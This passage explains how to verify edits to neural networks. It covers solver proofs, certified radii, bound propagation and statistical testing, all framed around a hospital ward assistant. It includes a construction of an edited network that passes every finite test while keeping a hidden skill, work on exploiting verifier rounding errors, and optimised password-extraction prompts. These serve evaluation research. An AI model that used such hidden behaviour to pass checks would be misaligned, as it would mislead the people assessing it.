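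A supplier can sometimes quickly rule out a box for a particular edit. If bound propagation shows that "4 grams" scores higher than "3 grams" for every weight setting in the box, no permitted edit can correct the dose. Otherwise the supplier can search the box for weights that give the new answer. If the search fails, the edit has to use weights outside the box, and the supplier needs a separate proof for the finished model.

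## Proving the effect of a finished edit over a range of inputs

Proving a claim about the finished model is simple for a fixed list of questions, because the supplier can run the edited ward assistant on all 20,000 dose questions and check the answers. But the hospital's fourth clause also covers every input within a distance ε of those questions. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the supplier cannot check them one by one. Uddin and colleagues prove the effect of edits on such regions for very small networks, and their results show that the difficulty grows quickly with network size.

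### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Uddin and colleagues search a region for violations using Z3, a general-purpose solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The method has four steps.

1. Convert every weight of the edited network to an exact fraction.
2. Describe each ReLU as two cases: its output equals its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.
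3. Add the conditions that the input lies in the region and that the output violates the claim.
4. Run the solver. "Satisfiable" comes with a violating input. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, which proves the claim.

For example, suppose that this output of an edited network signals an unwanted skill:

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.25

The supplier claims that g is never above zero for x between 0 and 1. The solver adds the constraint that g is above zero and checks the possible states of the two neurons.

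- If both are off, g is −0.25.
- If only the first is on, x is between 0.5 and 0.6, but g > 0 requires x > 0.625.
- If both are on, x is above 0.6, but g > 0 requires x < 0.55.
- The second can't be on alone, because x would have to be above 0.6 and at most 0.5.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so the claim is true. If the last constant were −0.15 instead of −0.25, the solver would find a counterexample such as x = 0.6, where g is 0.05.

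Text adds a complication because each position holds one of many tokens. When Uddin and colleagues encoded the choice of token directly, the solver ran out of time at every size they tried. They then allowed each position to hold any weighted mixture of token vectors. These mixtures include all the real tokens, so a proof for the mixtures also covers every real text of that length. However, the solver may find a counterexample that doesn't correspond to any real text.

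### The certified radius

Once a claim holds on a region, the supplier can look for its certified radius, the largest distance by which every side of the region can move outwards with the claim still true. In the example with −0.15, the claim holds for x between 0 and 0.5 and first fails just above 0.575, so the radius is 0.075.

The solver finds the radius by bisection. It tests a large extension, then halves the search range with each query. Narrowing the range from 0.5 to 0.001 takes at most 11 queries.

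Uddin and colleagues trained networks with two skills, A and B, removed A, and computed radii for the removal of A and the preservation of B.

| Edited network | Method | Removal of A | Preservation of B | B before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, skills in separate neurons | Solver | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Two inputs, skills entangled | Solver | At least 0.6 | 0.0961 | 0.0961 |
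| Three inputs, two hidden layers | Solver | At least 0.5 | 0.0742 | 0.0938 |
| Transformer with on/off gates, width 8 | Solver | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.0344 |
| Standard transformer, width 64 | Bound propagation | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 | Not given |

A small radius does not always mean that a skill is fragile. In the two-input networks, B should fire when the second input is above 0.5, and the region starts at 0.6. Extending the region by more than 0.1 would include inputs for which B should not fire. In the gate transformer, however, the edit cut B's radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125. Smaller disturbances can now break B, but a test on ordinary inputs would miss this side effect because B still works throughout its original region.

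Proving that an output stays below zero also does not show whether the network still responds to the removed feature. To check this, Uddin and colleagues gave the solver two copies of the edited network, with inputs that differ only in that feature, and bounded the difference between the outputs. In the network with separate skills, the edit reduced the largest possible difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In the entangled network, it fell only from 63 to 10, even though the solver had proved the removal. For the gate transformer, the difference was exactly zero.

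### Why passing every test is not enough

Uddin and colleagues prove that a supplier cannot get the same assurance from any finite test that chooses its inputs by a fixed rule and uses only the model's outputs. For any such test, some edited network passes it and still has the skill in part of the region.

The proof constructs such a network. A finite set of test inputs has finitely many first coordinates, so there is a gap between two neighbouring values. Choose a point c inside the gap and a width w small enough that no test value lies between c − w and c + w. Three neurons can then form a narrow "tent":

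tent(x) = β [ ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w) ]

Here x is the first coordinate. The tent is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w, and stays there.

The original network has a main group of neurons that produces the skill throughout the region, as well as the tent and a constant of −βw/2. The edit ablates the main group but leaves the tent, so the remaining output is

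g(x) = tent(x) − βw/2

At every test input the tent is zero and g is negative, so the skill appears to be gone in every test. Within w/2 of c, however, g is positive and the skill remains. Narrowing the tent makes this part of the region as small as desired. A second skill with its own neurons is unaffected, so the edit would also pass a solver's check that this second skill is preserved.

Choosing each test input based on earlier answers does not help. Suppose a network that has lost the skill passes the test. We can then add a tent that avoids every input the test used and is high enough to bring the skill back. The test would use the same inputs and get the same answers on this new network, so the new network must pass too.

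Uddin and colleagues built an example in which the skill survives in a band 0.0006 wide. A grid of 40,401 points missed the band because neighbouring points were 0.002 apart, but the solver found an input where the skill survives.

The theorem does not cover testers who draw inputs at random and accept a stated risk of error, or testers who examine the weights. For example, a limit on how steeply the output can change would rule out very narrow tents, but the tester would have to derive that limit from the weights.

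The theorem also does not show that ordinary edits leave such pockets. To test whether they do, Uddin and colleagues searched small trained networks, 80 for each number of inputs from two to five. They found no misleading edits among the 160 networks with two or three inputs, and three among the 160 with four or five. All three had passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random inputs and the checks on the second skill. None of two million further random points fell in the surviving pockets, so the pockets occupy less than 1.5 millionths of the input space at 95% confidence.

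Random inputs would rarely fall in a pocket that small. The pocket matters more if the specification allows no errors, or if someone searches for inputs that revive a removed skill.

### Ablation and steering

The same proof method can compare different ways of removing a skill. For a network with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues derive an exact relation between ablating a group of neurons C and steering them downwards by a dose s:

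steered output = ablated output + Σ wⱼ ReLU(zⱼ − s), summed over the neurons j in C

Here zⱼ is the input to neuron j before steering, and wⱼ is the neuron's weight in the output. If s exceeds the largest value that any zⱼ can take, all the extra terms are zero and the two edits are identical. If s is smaller, part of the skill may remain.

A larger dose can be less safe than a smaller one. Suppose three neurons have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3, their output weights are 4, −4 and 2, and the output has a constant of −1. Before steering, the output is 1 and the skill is present. A dose of 1 lowers the output to −1, but a dose of 2 raises it back to 1 because the second neuron, which has the negative weight, is now at zero. A dose of 3 lowers the output to −1 again. A certificate for one dose therefore doesn't guarantee safety at a larger dose unless all the weights wⱼ are zero or positive.

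Ablation leaves a second skill unchanged if that skill doesn't use the ablated neurons. Steering is often less selective. One common method takes the average activations with and without a skill and steers along the difference, which usually shifts many neurons. When Uddin and colleagues applied this method to the network with separate skills, B's certified radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. Larger doses broke B altogether. In the gate transformer, no dose they tried removed A and preserved B.

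These results favour ablation, but it protects other skills exactly only when the network has one hidden layer and the skills use separate neurons. Ablation also reduced B's radius in the deeper network and the gate transformer.

### Bounds for softmax and layer normalization

The gate transformer has on/off gates because the solver cannot handle standard attention exactly. Standard attention uses softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. Layer normalization rescales the vectors between layers by dividing by a quantity that depends on the input. Neither operation fits the linear conditions that make the solver's answers exact.

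For standard attention, Uddin and colleagues therefore used the tighter form of bound propagation, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear upper or lower limit and traces these limits back to the input. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this procedure for general network structures, including transformers.

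The function g from the solver example, with the constant −0.25, shows what the method gains and loses. Plain ranges put the first ReLU between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.4, so g is at most 1 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75. Linear bounds do better. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is never above x, and ReLU(x − 0.6) is never below (x − 0.6)/3. Then

g(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.6) − 0.25 = 0.35

The true maximum is −0.05, so the claim is true, but the method still fails to prove it. Splitting the region at 0.5 and 0.6 would fix this, because each ReLU is a straight line on every piece. Verifiers that split regions this way use "branch and bound", and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

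Attention also multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. The smaller of the two is the tighter bound, but it isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead use a weighted average of the two bounds, (1 − α)q + αk, which is valid for every α between 0 and 1. They search for the values of α that give the tightest result at the output.

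Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation to certify an edit to a standard transformer with two layers, four attention heads and a width of 64. They could not find a separate group of heads and neurons for skill A, so they blocked attention at chosen positions. This reduced accuracy on skill A to chance and left accuracy on skill B at 100%. The proof allows 448 input numbers to vary at once, about nine times as many as the largest exact proof allows.

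Bound propagation can be too cautious, so the radius it gives is only a lower limit on the true radius. An attack gives an upper limit by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that pushes the output fastest towards a violation. If the attack finds a violation at some distance, the true radius must be smaller than that distance.

| Claim | Proved radius | Smallest radius at which the attack succeeded |
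|---|---|---|
| A removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| B preserved, first part | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| B preserved, second part | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true radii could be three to ten times larger than the proved ones. On a small ReLU network, bound propagation found the same radii as the solver, which gives the exact answer there.

Replacing one token with another moves the input by at least 2.94, which is about 324 times the proved radius for removal and far larger than even the upper limits. The certificate therefore covers small disturbances to the token vectors but not a text with a different word in it. Exact proofs for the gate transformer are stronger in this respect because they cover every possible sequence of its tokens, as well as small disturbances to each token.

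### Where exact proofs stop

Uddin and colleagues measured how large a gate transformer the solver could handle within 300 seconds. They tested the solver on a claim about the unedited model, first for all token sequences and then for all sequences with disturbances of up to 0.005.

| Width | Attention heads | Tokens | Without disturbances | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
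| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | Out of time |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | Out of time |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | Out of time | Out of time |

More time would help only a little, because each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Verification of the largest model also failed with 30 minutes per query. A good solver discards most cases early, but theory suggests that no algorithm can do so reliably. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that exact verification is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications. Individual networks can still be easy to verify, but an algorithm that was fast on all such networks would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

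Checking a finished edit at least keeps the weights fixed. If the weights varied along with the inputs, the solver would have to handle products of unknowns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) identifies such products of weights and activations as the reason training ReLU networks belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

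A side effect is a change from the original model, and analysing the two models separately gives loose bounds on that change. Suppose an edit raises a weight from 2 to 2.1, and the input x lies between 0 and 1. The original output is between 0 and 2, and the edited output is between 0 and 2.1. Those ranges alone allow a difference anywhere from −2 to 2.1, but the actual difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1.

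Differential verification avoids this by tracking the difference itself. Let x be a layer's input in the original model, and let δ be the difference that has already built up in the edited one. If the edit changes the layer's weights from W to W + Δ, the difference after the multiplication is

(W + Δ) δ + Δ x

ReLU never increases the difference between the original and edited models' activations. For an edit that changes one matrix, as ROME does, this difference is exactly zero before that matrix, so the earlier layers add no error to the bound.

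*ReluDiff* (2020) applied this idea to pairs of networks with the same structure but different weights. At the time, one leading verifier could not prove that two identical networks were the same, however long it ran, and another stopped without a proof after several hours. *NeuroDiff* (2020) made the approach more precise and many orders of magnitude faster. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a refinement that makes the calculated difference between two identical networks exactly zero.

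In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove that a pruned network behaves like the original. They found that differential reasoning suits some definitions of "the same behaviour" much better than others. They proposed a definition based on the network's confidence, which allows guarantees for large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. Such a guarantee would be far more useful to the hospital than a radius too small to reach the next word.

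A supplier can also reuse parts of an old proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) records which sets of conditions contradicted each other in the proof for the original network, then checks whether they still do after compression. Many of these contradictions still hold after quantization. Pruning changes the neurons' behaviour more, so the new proof needs more search, and running time remains a weakness of the method. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) continues the work on comparing networks. For the ward assistant, a tool would also have to track the difference between the original and edited networks through attention and layer normalization.

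### The proof and the running program

Uddin and colleagues' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the running program rounds its results. They calculated that rounding changes the outputs of their small models by at most about 10⁻¹³, so they proved the main claims with safety margins of 10⁻⁹ for the two-input network and 10⁻⁶ for the gate transformer. Any claim proved with a margin above the rounding error also holds for the running program. They also constructed a claim with no margin, which the solver proved but the program violated on about a quarter of the region, although only by about 10⁻¹⁶.

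A language model would need a much larger margin for rounding error. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round far more coarsely than the 64-bit numbers in these experiments, and the errors pass through many more layers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses a solver to check what parts of small transformers compute, limits its proofs to exact arithmetic and tests the running program separately.

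The verifier can make rounding errors too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that someone who can alter a network's weights or structure can exploit such errors to make a bound-propagation method called CROWN give wrong results. Uddin and colleagues used CROWN for their standard transformer. An honest supplier is unlikely to produce such a network, but an assessor who does not trust the supplier has to consider the possibility.

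A proof can account for rounding by including the rounding rules, or developers can use quantized networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that proving a property of the deployed program is computationally much harder than proving it for the network in exact arithmetic. The order of additions can vary with the hardware and even between runs, so the proof may have to cover many possible programs.

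### Larger transformers

By late 2026, verifiers could handle somewhat larger transformers if the claim was simple. Liu, Zhang and Zhao certified that a sentiment classifier's output stays the same when the vector for one word changes slightly. Their models had up to six layers and a width of 512. On the six-layer models, their best method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as a method from 2020 did. They still consider transformer verification to be at a very early stage. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is about tighter bounds for softmax. None of this work certifies an edit, although a supplier could apply the same methods to an edited classifier.

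In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended these proofs to pretrained language models. They allowed every token vector in the input to vary by up to 0.002 in each coordinate. For BERT-tiny, a small sentiment classifier, they certified the output for 95 of 100 sentences. For GPT-2 with 124 million weights, they certified that the predicted token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for 20 of 50.

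These certificates have a gap because the method replaces several layers with a linear approximation and only estimates the upper limit on its error. Zhang and colleagues calculate the estimate from 30 sampled points and multiply it by 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2. They also derive a proved limit, but it is so loose that they do not use it. A number below a valid upper limit may also be below the true error, so they are wrong to argue that the estimate is safe because it is much smaller than the proved limit. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is good evidence but not a proof. The results for attention in the first layer do not depend on the estimate.

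The range of inputs is also small. A disturbance of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary. Computing time also rises steeply. For attention in the second layer of a GPT-2 with 355 million weights, Zhang and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per input. They certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to break 90.9%.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) can handle models of up to three billion weights because it tries to prove much less. The tool runs a model on a set of prompts, rebuilds each layer in a simple standard form and records the largest difference between the two versions. Its certificate also contains digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can check that they have the right model and repeat the measurements. In the experiments, the rebuilt layers have the same weights as the originals, so the small differences mainly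 show that the tool copied them correctly.

Andric also proves, with the proof checker Lean, how errors in single layers combine. If layer i is off by at most εᵢ, and layer j can enlarge a difference by at most a factor Lⱼ, the total error is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later layers j)

The theorem requires each εᵢ to hold for every input, but the tool measures it only on the traced prompts. The factors are also very large, with calculated limits of about 160,000 to 600,000 for five layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 22 layers. If every layer had a factor of 160,000, the formula would multiply an error in the first layer by about 10¹⁰⁹.

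In one experiment, Andric scaled the output of one feed-forward part of TinyLlama down to a third, hoping that the model would refuse more harmful requests. On the traced prompts, the layer's output changed by at most 4.26 and the final hidden state by at most 42.23. The edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, compared with none before, and its accuracy on 12 harmless ones stayed near 100%. Andric judged the answers with a keyword search.

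The hospital cannot tell from the number 42.23 whether a dose changed. Uddin and colleagues point out that a large movement can leave one skill intact while a small one damages another. For listed prompts, the hospital would learn more by reading the answers.

The largest models for which anyone has proved a statement about a region of inputs are still much smaller than the ward assistant is likely to be. Llama-3-8B, for comparison, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The supplier therefore cannot yet prove the part of the fourth clause that covers all inputs within a distance ε of the listed questions. The hospital would lose little by replacing that part with more listed wordings, because the regions that current methods can cover are too small to include a question with even one word changed.

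## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The fifth clause of the hospital's specification allows the edited ward assistant to give a worse answer than the original on at most 1 in 10,000 random requests, with 99% confidence. The supplier can support this clause by running both models on a random sample of requests and counting the harmful changes. This method works for a model of any size and doesn't require analysing the network's internals. Uddin and colleagues proved that no fixed set of tests can show that a skill is gone everywhere in a region. Random testing supports a weaker claim, a limit on how often something goes wrong, with a small risk of a false result.

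That risk comes from the sample, which may by chance contain none of the requests that go wrong. In certified unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data, the probability comes instead from random noise that the editing procedure adds to the weights. The guarantee concerns the distribution of models that this noise could produce.

### A sample without failures

Suppose the edit causes a harmful change on a fraction p of requests. The chance that n independent requests show no harmful change is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

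(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

A clean sample of 8,192 requests gives a limit of 0.037% at 95% confidence and 0.056% at 99%. The hospital's tolerance is 0.01%, so the supplier needs about 46,050 clean requests at 99% confidence, which is 19 days of the ward's traffic. The supplier can use recorded requests, so no patient has to be exposed to the edited model. A limit of one in a million would require about three million clean requests even at 95% confidence, which is more than three years of traffic.

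The requests must be independent draws. A random selection from last year's log qualifies, but 19 consecutive days do not, because nurses often ask several related questions in a row and the answers may all fail together. For this reason, Eamaz and Soltanalian count each passage as one observation, although they check eight predictions in it.

### Samples with some failures

If k of the n requests show a harmful change, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the value of p that solves

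Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = η, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n, and η is the permitted risk of error, which is 0.01 for the hospital. The left side of the equation is the chance of k or fewer failures. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule.

Allowing a few failures requires a larger sample but makes it less likely that a good model fails the test.

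| Harmful changes allowed | Requests needed for the hospital's clause | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46,050 | 63% |
| 1 | 66,400 | 86% |
| 2 | 84,100 | 95% |
| 3 | 100,500 | 98% |

A model ten times better than required would fail the shortest test more than a third of the time. The supplier has to choose a row before seeing any results, because moving down the table after each failure gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

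Hoeffding's inequality covers any score between 0 and 1, such as a pharmacist's rating of how serious a change is. With probability at least 1 − η, the average in the sample differs from the true average by at most

√( ln(2/η) / 2n )

For 8,192 requests at 95% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, about 41 times the zero-failure limit. It is this wide because the inequality does not account for how little the scores varied. A margin of 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence would require 265 million requests.

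### Comparing the models on the same requests

Testing both models on the same requests makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose each model answers 2% of requests wrongly, and the edit changes whether the answer is right on only 0.1% of all requests. If the supplier tested each model on a separate sample, chance differences between the samples would obscure the effect of the edit. Testing both on the same sample gives equal precision with about one thirty-ninth as many requests.

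However, a difference between two error rates lets improvements cancel harm. If an edit corrects 50 answers and makes 50 correct ones wrong, the difference is zero. Eamaz and Soltanalian avoid this in part of their work with a measure called positive damage, which counts only increases in error. The hospital's clause also counts only the answers that got worse.

If the ward assistant samples its words, the edited model will sometimes give a worse answer than the original by chance, which complicates the count. Running the original model twice on the same requests shows how often chance alone makes the second answer worse.

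### Several limits from one sample

Eamaz and Soltanalian found no failures in 8,192 passages for SmolLM2 with an 8-bit cache, yet they report a limit of 0.121%, more than three times the 0.037% that the zero-failure rule gives at 95% confidence. Their appendix explains why. They wanted all the statistical bounds in that experiment to hold together, with at most a 1 in 120 chance that any of them was false. There were 168 bounds, including those for other cache formats and for comparisons with other ways of choosing weights. Each bound therefore received an error probability of 1/(120 × 168), or 1/20,160:

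1 − (1/20,160)^(1/8,192) ≈ 9.91/8,192 = 0.121%

This division is called a Bonferroni correction. It works because the chance that at least one bound is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The correction loosens the bound only a little, since a single bound allowed the full 1 in 120 chance of being false would have been 0.058%.

Setting separate limits for groups of patients takes much more data, because each group needs its own large sample. If 2% of the ward's requests concern children, a clean sample of 46,050 contains about 921 of them, and the limit for children alone, at 99% confidence, rises to 1 in 200. The edited model could therefore pass the hospital's fifth clause while harming children's treatment at a rate far above the overall limit.

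### Using the same requests again

Suppose the test reveals one harmful change, the supplier corrects that answer, and the model then passes on the same requests. The zero-failure rule no longer applies, because the supplier has fitted the model to the sample.

The same problem arises in medical software, where good test data are scarce. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test a series of modifications on the same data. The developer learns only whether each modification passed, but can use those results to choose the next one. Over T rounds, the possible sequences of results form a tree with 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests. A Bonferroni correction over the whole tree limits the probability of wrongly approving any modification, whatever strategy the developer uses.

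For 12 monthly edits of the ward assistant, the tree has 4,095 tests. The supplier would need about 129,000 clean requests, which it could reuse all year. If it drew a fresh sample for every edit, it would need about 553,000 requests in total, and the chance of approving at least one bad edit could reach 12% over the year.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues consider the plain correction too strict, since most modifications resemble each other and many are improvements. When their procedures approve a modification, they pass its error allowance on to later tests. They also account for the similarity between modifications. In their experiments, these procedures approved substantially more good modifications while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

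*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that errors from repeated tests can add up and let performance decline gradually, a problem called "bio-creep". The hospital's clause limits this by requiring every comparison to be with the original model, which is one of the policies described in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019).

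### A grader that makes mistakes

If two pharmacists each judged all 46,050 pairs of answers at one minute per pair, each would need 767 hours. They can skip pairs with identical text, but the rest may still be too many, so the supplier may want a language model to judge them.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how a judge's mistakes distort the result. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is R, the judge flags a fraction

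FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R

Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 1% of the ward assistant's answers if the edit did no harm, and 1.0094% if the harm is at the hospital's limit. Distinguishing these figures would take millions of requests, even if the supplier knew both error rates exactly.

In practice the supplier has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues lower the pass mark to allow for this. With a tolerance α, the model passes if the flagged fraction is below

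α′ − z √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

where α′ is the flagged fraction expected at the tolerance, n is the number of answers judged, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labelled. For 95% confidence, z is 1.64. The last two terms under the root are the price of not knowing the judge's error rates.

Their main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers. In that setting, a sufficiently accurate judge makes the test better at recognising good models than the human labels alone. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to handle, because a random set of 1,000 labelled answers would probably contain no harmful changes, so the supplier could not estimate how many the judge misses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gets more precise estimates from few labels by constraining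 the judge's error rates, but this introduces a small bias that could still be larger than the certificate's limit.

The supplier also cannot assume that a judge tested on the original model will be equally accurate on the edited one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's bias can depend on the style or length of the answers, so the bias can change even when the prompts stay the same.

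A judge is more useful to the hospital as a filter, with pharmacists reading every pair it flags. False alarms then take up their time but don't affect the limit. Because the judge can miss failures, the required sample rises from 46,050 to about 51,200 if it catches at least 90% of harmful changes. With a 1% false alarm rate, the pharmacists would read roughly 510 pairs. The supplier would still need evidence that the judge catches at least 90%, for example from testing it on known harmful changes that resemble those an edit might cause.

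### Users, settings and attackers

The limit applies only to requests that resemble the sample. Suppose the edit spoils 1 in 250 answers about children and no others. When 2% of requests are about children, the overall failure rate is 0.8 in 10,000, which meets the hospital's tolerance. If the hospital opens a children's ward and that share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 8 in 10,000 without any change to the model. In the worst case, every request of a new kind fails, so if 1% of requests are new, a guaranteed rate of 1 in 10,000 could become about 1 in 100.

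Reweighting the old sample can correct for a known change in the mix of requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests outside one system's intended scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

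Reweighting cannot help if the right answers change while the requests look the same, as would happen after new medical guidance. The system then needs fresh labels, and the change can take a long time to detect. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring 2,000 requests detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

A change in how the model runs can also invalidate the result. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studies a method that returns a set of candidate answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On one dataset, the set included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and deployment used the same number format and sampling temperature. When these settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst mismatches. The drop was much smaller on some other datasets. An edit is also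 a change of this kind, and *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) argues that a statistical guarantee calibrated before a model update does not carry over to the updated model. The supplier therefore has to test the edited ward assistant in the exact configuration that the hospital will use.

The assumption of random requests doesn't hold for attackers, because they can search for an input that makes the model fail and then use it repeatedly. In tests on a small language model that held secret passwords, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that the mildest family of prompts always had less than a 0.7% chance of extracting a password, while prompts optimised to extract them had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. A low failure rate on the ward's ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when someone is trying to make it fail.

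### Checking the results before the test ends

A supplier who watches the results come in will be tempted to stop testing as soon as they look good. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulated this for updates whose true rate of unwanted change was exactly at a 2% limit. A supplier who recomputed the Clopper–Pearson bound after every five samples and stopped at the first pass would have approved 33% of these updates, although the intended error rate was 5%.

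Anytime-valid methods remain correct however often someone looks and whenever the test stops. The simplest method spreads the permitted error η over all possible stopping points. Sample size n receives a share of

ηₙ = 6η / (π² n²)

and these shares add up to η over all n. Using ηₙ in Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for every n, and with probability at least 1 − η all the intervals are correct at once. At 8,192 requests and 95% confidence, the margin grows from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

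Betting gives tighter limits. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the ward assistant's rate of harmful changes is below 1 in 10,000. The odds are fair at that rate, so if the true rate is at or above it, the gambler cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If it does reach 100, the supplier can stop and claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This record of wealth is called an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same principle to the evaluation of language models.

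If the gambler stakes everything on each request, wealth reaches 100 after 46,050 clean requests, exactly as under the zero-failure rule, but a single failure ends the test. Staking half lets the supplier continue after a failure but makes the test longer. Each clean request then multiplies the wealth by 1.00005, and each failure roughly halves it. Without failures, this test takes about 92,100 requests, and every failure adds about 13,900.

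*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses both methods for experiments that change something inside a network and measure the effect. Each claim is about an average score between 0 and 1, taken over stated distributions of inputs and internal changes. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a digit classifier with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial swapped some internal values between two images in both networks and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer.

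When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed in 99.0% of trials. The betting method needed 64 trials to establish agreement of at least 90%, while the method based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141. A fixed plan of 29 trials without a failure would have given the same 95% confidence, so for yes-or-no results the betting method saves trials mostly in comparison with Hoeffding's. Its advantage is clearer for graded scores, where the zero-failure plan can't be used. Asiaee tested how much of GPT-2 Small's ability to identify who receives an object in a sentence depends on 13 attention heads. Showing that restoring these heads recovers at least 90% of the ability on average took 102 trials with the betting method and 1,875 with Hoeffding's.

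The result depends heavily on the chosen distribution. When each value had a 50% chance of being swapped, agreement between the same two digit classifiers fell to 68.9%. Asiaee also warns that a valid interval does not show that the score measures the right thing.

The method lets the tester concentrate on likely failures without distorting the result. Suppose 1% of the ward's requests concern the corrected drug. The supplier could draw half the sample from ordinary traffic and half from requests about that drug, which would then make up 50.5% of the sample. If each drug request is given a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and each other request a weight of 2, the weighted average still estimates the harm in ordinary traffic. Sampling this way finds failures near the edit sooner but can slow certification. In the digit experiment, a similar scheme raised the number of trials from 64 to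 131.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to detect changes in a model's behavior. Without access to the weights, a tester gives the same prompts to an old and a new model, scores the answers for a property such as toxicity, and bets that the two sets of scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The researchers fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training and compared 10 altered versions of each with the original. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time with 2,000 prompts, and hundreds were often enough. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

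This test controls the risk of a false alarm, but a certificate has to control the risk of approving a bad model. If the test raises no alarm, the edit may be harmless or the sample may be too small to reveal the harm. The test also compares the overall distributions of scores, so it would miss an edit whose gains and losses leave the distribution unchanged, such as one that swaps the scores of some good answers with those of equally many bad ones.

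### Certified unlearning

Suppose the supplier trained the ward assistant on letters about patients, and one patient withdraws consent. Retraining the model without that patient's letters would take a lot of compute. Certified unlearning instead changes the existing model so that its weights are statistically hard to distinguish from those of a reference model that never used those letters.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition with two parameters, ε and δ, which here have nothing to do with distances between inputs or tolerated error. For every set O of possible weights,

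Pr[unlearned weights in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference weights in O] + δ

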